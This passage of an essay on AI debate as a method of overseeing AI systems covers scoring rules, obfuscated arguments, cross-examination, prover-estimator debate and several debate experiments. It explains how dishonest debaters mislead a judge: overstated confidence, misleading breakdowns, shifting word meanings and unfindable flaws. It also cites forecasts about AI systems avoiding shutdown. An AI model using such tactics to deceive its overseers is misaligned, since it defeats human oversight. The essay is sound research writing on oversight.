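Records can help when the dispute is about a frequency. Suppose the city has 1,024 records of sound beams on hot days with heavy traffic, and the engineers disagree about how many show high readings. They can halve the records each round and reach a single record after ten rounds. Irving and colleagues point out that such debates get longer as the data grow, and that the judge has to understand how the debaters describe each subset. The debate also settles only the count, so the engineers may still disagree about whether records from older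 bridges are relevant to this one.

### Stating and scoring confidence

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to state their confidence in each point. Barnes and Christiano noticed that this causes a problem if the debater with the better-looking answer simply wins. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99 per cent. The dishonest debater looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98 per cent of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate their confidence.

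Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, which awards points so that debaters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer. In the example, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one whenever the claim is true, but loses about 5.3 points whenever it is false. Over a hundred such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points on the true ones and loses about 10.6 on the false ones. Barnes and Christiano would train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning.

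Irving and colleagues had seen a related problem in Go, where a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight because only winning counts. A losing debater might take similar risks by misleading the judge. They suggested letting the judge award any score between −1 and 1, so that debaters would have a reason to avoid risks that made their average result worse.

A weather forecaster's score depends on whether it rains. In the bridge debate nobody has cut the beam open, so the debaters earn points by predicting the judge's ruling instead. If the judge always counts three readings as three independent pieces of evidence, a scoring rule will reward debaters for doing the same.

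Dependence between claims also causes trouble when debaters give each claim a separate probability. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the dishonest debater argues that if claims A and B are both true, the honest debater's answer is wrong. The honest debater is confident that A and B can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. Giving each a 50 per cent chance doesn't express this, because if the claims were independent, both would be true a quarter of the time.

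Barnes and Christiano therefore require both debaters to answer each question assuming that the questioner's earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then give A a 50 per cent chance, and B no chance if A is true. These probabilities correctly record what the honest debater believes, but the judge still needs a reason to accept them. The honest debater's reason may be a separate argument for the opposite answer, which doesn't help the judge find a flaw in A or B.

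### True claims in a misleading framework

A debater can also mislead the judge by choosing which questions to ask. *Writeup* reports that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made individually true claims that, within that breakdown, led to the wrong answer. Debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack such a case than when the honest debater built the case. Partly for this reason, Barnes and Christiano had both debaters present their arguments at the same time, so that neither could set the terms by going first.

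In the bridge example, the first engineer might ask how much strain the steel can bear, how much the gauges show, and whether this beam has ever shown so much before. True answers to all three could make the beam look close to failure, but they leave out the load that the neighbouring beams can take up. The second engineer can use the meta-question to point this out, and a level 3 judge can confirm the omission. The judge's task is harder if both analyses cover the whole bridge and the engineers prefer different simplifications because of how well each has worked elsewhere.

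A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's update doubted that debate could handle the disagreements people care about most, arguing that wrong beliefs come in sets and make each other harder to refute. For example, an atheist may object that a God who explains life would have to be even more complex than life. A believer who holds that God is perfectly simple will reject that premise and has a whole philosophy to support the answer. This is a good reason not to expect the two sides to agree, but debate only needs the judge to reach the right answer. It is more worrying if the judge already shares one side's set of beliefs.

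### Questioning separate copies

Dishonest debaters can do something similar with a single word, by changing its meaning during the debate. *Writeup* gives an example from a puzzle about an iceberg that floats in a tub and has an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the tub needn't overflow, because the air has stopped displacing water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater uses whichever meaning suits the part of the argument under attack.

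Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent. When the dishonest debater makes the claim about the iceberg, the system saves a copy of that debater. Later the honest debater can ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater then attacks whichever part is false on the meaning the copy gives or, if the copy's answers are inconsistent, shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

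Human debaters can't copy themselves, so they need a substitute. In one version, each debater has a teammate who answers in the copy's place, knowing only what the debater had said and written down when making the claim.

In theory, cross-examination lets debate go beyond PSPACE. Checking a long computation by halving it works only if the judge can read the dishonest debater's statement of the memory's contents at the midpoint. If the memory is exponentially large, the dishonest debater can only describe it vaguely. It may then be possible to fill in the details to fit either half of the computation, but not both at once, so the honest debater can't tell which half to attack.

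With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, for the value of any single bit in the memory at any step. The copy's usual answers together describe an enormous record of the whole computation that nobody ever writes out. Because the honest debater is a copy of the same model, with unlimited computing power it can work out those answers, find an incorrect step and steer the debate there. The judge then checks the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to avoid being caught, the honest debater asks the saved copy about it several times and will very probably get an answer that contradicts the change.

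This raises the limit to NEXP, the class of questions whose yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably much larger.

The engineers' dispute, however, may involve no inconsistency. If the first engineer sincerely counts the gauges as independent, every copy of that engineer will give the same answer, as will every copy of a debater who consistently uses a misleading framework. Cross-examination would be more useful against a debater who treats the gauges as independent when adding up the evidence but admits elsewhere that they often go wrong together.

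*Writeup* also mentions difficulties with the method. A debater might avoid committing to anything, though this would make it hard to build an argument. Debaters also have an incentive to be unpredictable to the opponent while agreeing with their own copies. Since the opponent is a copy too, Barnes and Christiano suspected that the game has no stable solution, which could make training erratic.

### Competing to interpret the same data

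Economists have studied a form of persuasion in which everyone sees the same data. In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), persuaders can't hide or change the data and compete only by offering models, meaning interpretations that say how probable the data would be in each possible state of the world. The listener adopts the model under which the observed data were most probable, given what the listener already believed. In symbols, the listener prefers model m to model m′ if

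Pr(h | m, μ₀) > Pr(h | m′, μ₀)

where h is the data and μ₀ is the listener's prior belief about the state of the world.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of an investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The entrepreneur's chance of success has in fact stayed the same throughout, and the investor initially considers every value of it equally likely. On this true model, the sixth startup has a 57 per cent chance of success. The entrepreneur, who wants the money, says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, which raises the figure to 80 per cent. The investor adopts this false model because it fits the past results better. The exact run of results had a probability of 8.3 per cent under the false model and 1.7 per cent under the true one.

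The false model fits better because the entrepreneur chose the moment of change after seeing the results, which an opponent in a debate could point out. If the investor had thought beforehand that such a change was ten times less likely than a steady chance of success, they should still favour the true model by 2 to 1, because the false one fits only five times better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a listener who has no such prior opinion about models, and who can't invent new ones or discount a model because someone tailored it to the data. They report that their main results hold qualitatively if listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders, or average the models they hear instead of choosing one.

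The same rule gives a strange result in the bridge example. Suppose the gauges really are independent, the earlier figures of 80 and 40 per cent still hold, and the judge hears three models.

| Model | Probability of three high readings | Belief that the beam is failing |
|---|---|---|
| The true one, with independent gauges | 15% | 67% |
| All three gauges always read high on failing beams and never on sound ones | 20% | 100% |
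| The gauges were bound to read high whatever the state of the beam | 100% | 20% |

If the first engineer exaggerates and the second states the truth, the judge accepts the exaggeration. If the second engineer instead claims that the gauges were bound to read high, the judge prefers that model to both of the others and goes back to the original 20 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general trade-off between fitting the data and changing the listener's mind. A model that raises a belief from 20 to 100 per cent, a fivefold increase, can make the data at most 1/5 probable. A model that makes the data look inevitable fits perfectly but gives the listener no reason to change their mind.

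Competition between persuaders can therefore correct one who claims too much, but it may do so by making the listener ignore the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam contrast this with competition to reveal information, which often pushes listeners towards the truth. This is a serious problem for debates about inference, because the usual argument for having an opponent comes from disputes where the opponent can reveal information. The mock jurors who heard a second expert behaved much as this theory would predict, doubting sound testimony as well as flawed testimony.

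It may even be bad for honest debaters. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader who wants the listener to hold the right belief often does better with a false model that leads to that belief and fits the data more closely than the true model does. More data doesn't necessarily help, because persuaders have less room when the data have only one reasonable interpretation but more when there are many. Giving the judge the bridge's complete files might make it easier to find a pattern that supports either side.

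One possible safeguard is to make debaters commit to an interpretation before they see the data. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who must do this but may offer several interpretations. The listener again adopts whichever best fits what they observe. An engineer could say in advance that high readings would mean a failing beam and low readings would mean loose gauges. For the safeguard to work, each debater would therefore have to commit to a single interpretation that covers all possible readings.

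Real debaters can criticise each other's models, unlike the persuaders in this theory, so a good debate might do better than the theory predicts. To find out, experimenters need to record judges' beliefs before and after a debate, because a judge who returns to a correct prior belief may have learned nothing from the evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, and measured their accuracy, confidence and changes of belief with and without AI advice. Its results favour debate, but its judges assessed whether claims were factually true, so it doesn't directly test disputes about how to weigh agreed facts. It also compared debate with the easily beaten version of consultancy, in which the adviser is wrong half the time.

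### Experts who looked for the facts behind their disagreement

If most disagreements about inference come down to some fact that nobody has checked, experts who disagree should be able to find that fact. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, tested this on a question with very large disagreement, the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported on 22 people who discussed the question for eight weeks.

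Of the eleven participants who were sceptical of the risk, nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven were concerned experts, whom the project found through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Both groups read background material, held discussions online and by video, and made forecasts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

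Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change participants' forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. For each crux, participants estimated the probability they would give a catastrophe under each possible answer.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
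| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said the arguments they heard during the project weren't what changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A crux this good should close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The two groups also tended to find different questions informative. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

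The groups agreed about some important facts. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But they expected very different consequences. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic's date was 2450.

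Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The two groups can accept both observations and still disagree about which is the better guide to AI. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

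One reader of the summary suggested that the last difference might come from the question itself, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that when such an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. A debate judge would have to decide between these positions too, and learning more about current AI systems might not help much.

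This is fairly strong evidence that able people can't always trace a disagreement to facts they could soon check, but it has limits as a test of debate. The researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly, and they had no judge. A judge might have learned something even though the participants hardly changed their views. The 5 per cent figure is for a single crux, and several together might close more of the gap. Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody can observe yet, such as how often advanced systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.

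Most of the cruxes should have answers by 2030, when it will be clearer which group's short-term forecasts were more accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that accuracy should affect which group we believe about 2100.

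## Long arguments in which no one can find the flaw

Long arguments, such as some about AI risk, cause a problem for debate because both debaters may know that an argument contains an error while neither can find it. Decomposition then fails, since the honest debater doesn't know which part to challenge. A level 3 judge can confirm a flaw once someone points it out, but in this case nobody can point it out.

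When people debated physics puzzles under Barnes and Christiano's rules, an honest debater could know that the opponent's answer was wrong and still not find the mistake in a long argument for it, because every step looked plausible. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

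Whether a complicated argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge hears one debater say it is probably free of serious errors and the other say it probably isn't. Checking a few steps rarely helps, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct.

It's unclear how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, but Barnes told Filan that they hadn't robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and become pessimistic, and she didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

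### A number that certainly isn't prime

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. It is a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but showing that the number isn't prime is easy. If n is a prime above 2, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run a similar test on RSA-2048 in well under a second.

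The honest debater presents a test like this, with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no smaller prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one could find the factors. The honest debater could work out the true count for each half when the debate was about counting primes, but nobody knows a practical way to do the equivalent here. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the test must contain an error somewhere.

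Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate. An error in the proof of the test should be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find an error is therefore good evidence that none exists, whereas the honest debater's failure to find a factor is hardly evidence at all. A judge could probably understand this difference. Barnes and Christiano couldn't see a similar difference between the honest and dishonest arguments in their physics examples. They also mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

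Knowledge of a field might help a judge even when nobody can find the error. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might seem suspicious to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. But the reasons for suspicion may come from experience that the debater can't convey to the judge.

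### What random checks can find

If nobody knows where the error is, the judge can still check steps at random, but would need to check many of them. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, ten random checks have only a 1 per cent chance of finding it, and a 90 per cent chance requires 900 checks. Halving the argument in each round doesn't help if the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, because the debate still ends at one step out of 1,000, which is unlikely to be the one with the error.

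The judge also needs great confidence in each step. To be 90 per cent confident in the conclusion, the judge in the earlier thirty-step example needed about 99.65 per cent confidence in every step. With 1,000 steps, the judge would need about 99.99 per cent. In the partly written honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was whether its probability was nearly 100 per cent or 96 per cent. A lay judge can't reasonably be expected to tell those probabilities apart on a physics question.

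A judge who shares the experts' concepts can accept larger steps, so the argument can be shorter. Suppose such a judge can follow in six steps an argument that would take a layperson thirty. Each step now requires about 98.3 per cent confidence, and if one step is wrong, a random check has a one in six chance of landing on it instead of one in thirty. The honest debater may also find the error more easily, because the shorter argument is closer to how an expert would solve the problem. These advantages depend on the judge being right about the larger steps, which requires understanding the concepts as well as knowing the terms.

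### What debate can settle when computing power is limited

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can find any error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA.

MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is much like NP, except that the checker can use chance and may occasionally be wrong. Merlin, a powerful wizard who may lie, writes a proof of polynomial length. Arthur, a king with limited time, checks it with a quick procedure that may involve coin tosses. A yes-or-no question belongs to MA if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof that Arthur accepts more than two-thirds of the time, and whenever the answer is no, he accepts each proof less than one-third of the time. Arthur can make mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the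 check.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could handle an argument far too large to write out by examining only the parts that mattered. If the honest debater can't be relied on to find errors in such an argument, the judge can trust only arguments that a debater could write out and check in full, or those robust enough to survive a few errors. In theory, debate can then settle no more questions than a single adviser who, like Merlin, supplies a complete proof without facing an opponent.

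An opponent can still save the judge a great deal of reading, since a proof of polynomial length may run to millions of lines. A reader proposed that each debater write out a full argument in language the judge understands, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. Barnes and Christiano accept that this works, but only where someone can write out the whole argument, and they describe it as close to how people would probably run debate in practice.

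### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues developed a similar idea into doubly-efficient debate, so called because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Everyone agrees beforehand on a procedure for reaching or checking an answer, and some of its steps may require human judgement. One debater carries out the procedure and records the result of every step. The opponent names a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

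An honest opponent can find the error by carrying out the same procedure, which takes about as much computation as solving the problem directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater then wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 would fail because the debater would have to write out the division by every possible factor, in more than 10^300 lines.

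Human judgements vary, so in another version of debate the first debater predicts them. One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The agreed plan is to find the studies, keep randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, leave out any with clear flaws, and analyse the rest statistically. Suppose the first debater excludes a study and predicts a 75 per cent chance that a human rater would call it clearly flawed. If the opponent disputes this prediction, raters examine the study. The first debater wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75 per cent, and loses otherwise.

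The proof for noisy judgements assumes that small changes in the raters' answers have only a limited effect on the result. If changing each answer's probability by one percentage point can change the final probability by at most K points, the number of ratings needed grows with K². That number doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it can still be very large. When K is 1, the published formula requires roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different ones.

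This method treats the raters' judgement as correct, which matters more for a dispute about inference. If most raters would miss a subtle flaw in a study, a debater can win by predicting that they will miss it. The agreed plan also determines how the studies bear on the conclusion, so the debate won't settle whether it was right to combine them. In another version, the first debater proposes the plan and justifies it step by step. The raters must then be able to tell whether each step is sound, which may take more expertise than spotting a flaw in one study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' slides on the method list both obfuscated arguments and biases in human judgement as problems for future work.

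### Saying how likely each step is to be wrong

Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of decomposition, that the debaters can open only a small part of an argument. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, they can still do this. The debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely the answer is to be right. The prover earns a small initial reward, which is larger on average if the estimator agrees.
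2. The prover breaks the answer into smaller claims. The estimator says how likely each is to be true, and how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks the chosen claim into smaller claims, the estimator gives probabilities for those, and they continue until the judge can rule on one.

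The probabilities in each round imply a probability for the claim from the round before. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 60 per cent chance, and the prover said this was too low. If the probabilities for its parts now imply a 90 per cent chance, the prover gains 0.3 points, multiplied by a weight for that round. If they imply 50 per cent, the prover loses 0.1 points, multiplied by the same weight. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

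To see why obfuscation doesn't help the prover, suppose it divides a false answer into ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true but says that they can't all be true. The prover picks one claim and says that 90 per cent is too low. If the judge now rules on that claim, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, which averages zero. The estimator has kept the false answer's probability low without finding the error.

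An honest prover can beat an estimator who wrongly doubts a true answer. The estimator must either keep up the false doubts until the judge contradicts them or change the probabilities along the way, and the prover can predict the direction of that change. The weights grow from round to round, so the prover's eventual gain is larger than any earlier losses.

But a dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a sound argument with a hundred necessary steps, by giving each step a 99 per cent chance and saying that they can't all be right. The prover knows that every step is correct, but gains only 0.01 points by objecting that the probability of one step is too low. The estimator's tactic looks just like the correct response to an obfuscated argument, so the method has to reject both the sound argument and the obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that debate will therefore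 sometimes reject correct answers, because the prover can defend them only with arguments of this kind.

They prove that an honest prover who knows the answers to all the smaller claims, and has a suitably robust argument, earns at least a fixed reward on average whatever the estimator does. They also prove that a prover who often gives wrong answers earns less against a suitable estimator, whether or not the arguments are obfuscated. Training the prover to maximise its reward while the estimator adapts should therefore favour correct answers.

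In the proof, the estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the extra amount rises steeply with the number of claims in each round. One factor in the bound is about a billion for ten claims. The results are averages over many questions, so they don't guarantee that the debate will get any particular question right. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original paper's definition of robustness.

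### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this robustness "stability." An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε when each correct answer to a smaller claim is replaced by a wrong one with a probability of at most ε. The errors may be related in any way. If ρ is low, nobody can overturn the conclusion without casting substantial doubt on some of the smaller claims.

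Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we accept whatever most sound studies show. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, must be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion depended on all of 99 studies being right, ρ would be 99.

The table applies this to 99 studies. It gives the smallest number of favourable studies that must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, and the chance that checking ten favourable studies at random would find at least one of the wrong ones.

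| The argument | Studies that must be wrong | ρ | Chance of finding one in ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and all 99 agree | 50 | 2 | 99.9% |
| A majority is enough, and 66 agree | 17 | 4 | 96% |
| A majority is enough, and 55 agree | 6 | 9 | 72% |
| A majority is enough, and 50 agree | 1 | 50 | 20% |
| All 99 must be right | 1 | 99 | 10% |

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use this connection to random checks to build a simpler method. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, or picks one of them at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. The honest opponent never has to work out which claim is false. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the method has guarantees that hold for each question separately,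 and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

The number of debates needed still grows quickly with the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of claims, one debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a wrong answer, so the judge may need thousands of debates. Checking every final claim would take far more work, since breaking each claim into 99 smaller ones would produce about 9.5 billion final claims. A judge who knew enough to rule on claims two levels higher would raise the chance to at least 1 in 64, so expertise can greatly reduce the work even when the method is sound for a less expert judge.

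Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better on the same breakdown of an argument if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and getting answers. The need for stability is therefore not just a weakness of one set of rules. Doing substantially better would require using more information about how people reach their judgements, or finding a better way to break down the argument.

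Some disputes about inference plausibly meet the condition, such as a dispute over whether a drug works when dozens of separate trials mostly point the same way, or a legal dispute over the facts in which several independent pieces of evidence support one account. A closely divided body of research doesn't meet it, nor does a long chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary, or a contract in which one misplaced comma can change a company's obligations. Many of the theoretical arguments about AI that divided the forecasters probably don't meet it either.

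Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the important questions might divide into those that depend on precise reasoning, like mathematical proofs, and those that depend on noisy evidence. A computer could check formal proofs for the first group, and prover-estimator debate could handle the second. This would leave out long informal arguments that depend on every step and that only a person can check, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think we should be suspicious of those anyway. Their suspicion is sensible, but many of the honest arguments about the physics puzzles had roughly this form and reached correct conclusions.

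### Agreeing how the evidence fits together

An argument can depend on one crucial claim and still be stable. Suppose the first engineer concludes that the bridge's beam is failing because at least two of three gauges read high and the gauges err independently. The argument fails if the claim of independence is false or if at least two of the readings are wrong. There are few ways to overturn it, and its ρ is 2.5. Under the method of Li and colleagues, an opponent who knew nothing about the calibration would check the claim of independence 40 per cent of the time and each reading 20 per cent of the time.

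This works only if the engineers include independence in the argument. If they and the judge agree at the start that two high readings are enough to show the beam is failing, all three readings will pass inspection and the judge will accept a bad conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that everyone accepts a simple rule for combining the smaller claims, and that a person can easily verify that it gives the right answer when those claims are right. In their example, they suppose that we would believe a claim if most correct published papers supported it. Someone who gives large trials more weight than small ones would reject that rule.

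These results assume that nobody disputes which claims support which conclusions. They help with a disagreement about inference once the debaters have restated it as a disagreement about smaller claims and the judge can see how those claims bear on the conclusion. The debaters could treat the rule linking the claims to the conclusion as another claim and break that down, but they would need another rule to do so. Two engineers who disagree about whether to analyse one beam or the whole bridge may never find a rule that both accept and a lay judge can verify.

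A judge may not need an opposing debater when an argument is stable, meaning that a small share of wrong human answers wouldn't change the result. *How to Avoid Debate* describes methods for checking one model's work in such cases by testing a sample of the answers. The paper also cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation, because a checker would have to examine every answer if a single error could change the outcome. The paper's methods need an exact description of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can break down an argument as they go.

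### Debaters who have to learn what persuades the judge

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi) suggests making results more robust by asking several people or asking one question in different ways. This helps with careless mistakes, but not if most lay judges share a misunderstanding, as they might about the accuracy of a medical test. Such errors may do damage in training out of proportion to their number.

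Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning honest strategy may exist without the debater ever learning it. They also think an AI system's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world than from greater computing power, which would make it more like an expert's experience than a long calculation. In their model, the debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides, and they see the verdict after each debate but never the correct answer. In some cases that Lechner and colleagues construct, debaters can learn to answer correctly after a limited number of mistakes if they cooperate, but not if they oppose each other.

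Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who sometimes gives the wrong verdict. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, its error rate can eventually approach the share of wrong labels, provided the problem is learnable at all. They prove that debate has no such general guarantee. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then on some problems k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10, a hundred wrong verdicts could therefore lead to on the order of a thousand wrong answers. These are worst cases, and real debaters may do much better, but a judge who decides 99 per cent of final steps correctly could still train a system that is wrong much more than 1 per cent of the time.

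## Experiments that separate missing facts from weaker reasoning

We need experiments to find out how often real judges reach the wrong verdict, and why. In a hidden-evidence experiment, the debaters see a text or image that the judge can't see, which imitates a factual disagreement. In a visible-evidence experiment, the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well about it, which is closer to an inferential disagreement.

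The best-known experiments ran between 2018 and 2024, and nearly all of their clearly encouraging results came from setups that hid evidence from the judge. The language models they used are long outdated, and researchers have since trained models specifically to debate and tested judges who can see the whole problem.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used images of handwritten digits rather than language. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it on pixels picked at random from the digit's strokes, and it then named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four.

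In the debate, two programs saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose misleading ones. The judge then decided which claimed digit better fitted the revealed pixels. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

Some of this gain came from the judge having to choose between two digits instead of ten, although the experimenters partly offset that by trying all nine false digits on each image and counting a win for the liar if any worked. In a harder version, the liar claimed nothing in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The judge was then right 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four, so about half of the original gain remained with six pixels and a third with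 four. The debaters were also unusually good, because before each move they tested 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, which nobody can do with a human judge.

The most successful lies were that a 5 was an 8 and that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect these lies worked because the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater could have disproved the 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it. So the judge could reach the wrong answer even when every fact it saw was true.

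Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which the debaters argue over whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest debater might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar replies that it is a blade of grass, and the honest debater points out that if it were, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals. Irving and colleagues report that lying successfully was extremely hard in informal play, but they left formal tests to others.

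### A story the judge could not read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested debate on written texts, using reading-comprehension questions from a collection called QuALITY. The texts were old science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. They chose questions that most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look through the story, but that everyone got right with unlimited time.

Only the debaters had read the story. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each of the two answers after every round, and took a small penalty for continuing. Nineteen people, including twelve from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

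Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 25. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time.

When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right in 87 per cent of consultancies when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one.

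A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested AI debaters on the same kind of question. The best debater, built on GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and a program checked every quotation. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate did not change their accuracy.

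*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes how Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model as debaters and judge. The debaters learned to write arguments that convinced the judge, while the judge learned to pick the right answer. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent. A "blind" judge trained on the questions and answers alone stayed at about 67 per cent. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy, in contrast to Khan and colleagues' result.

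| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Judge without the story or any help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% (judges' own starting estimates) | 74% | 84% |
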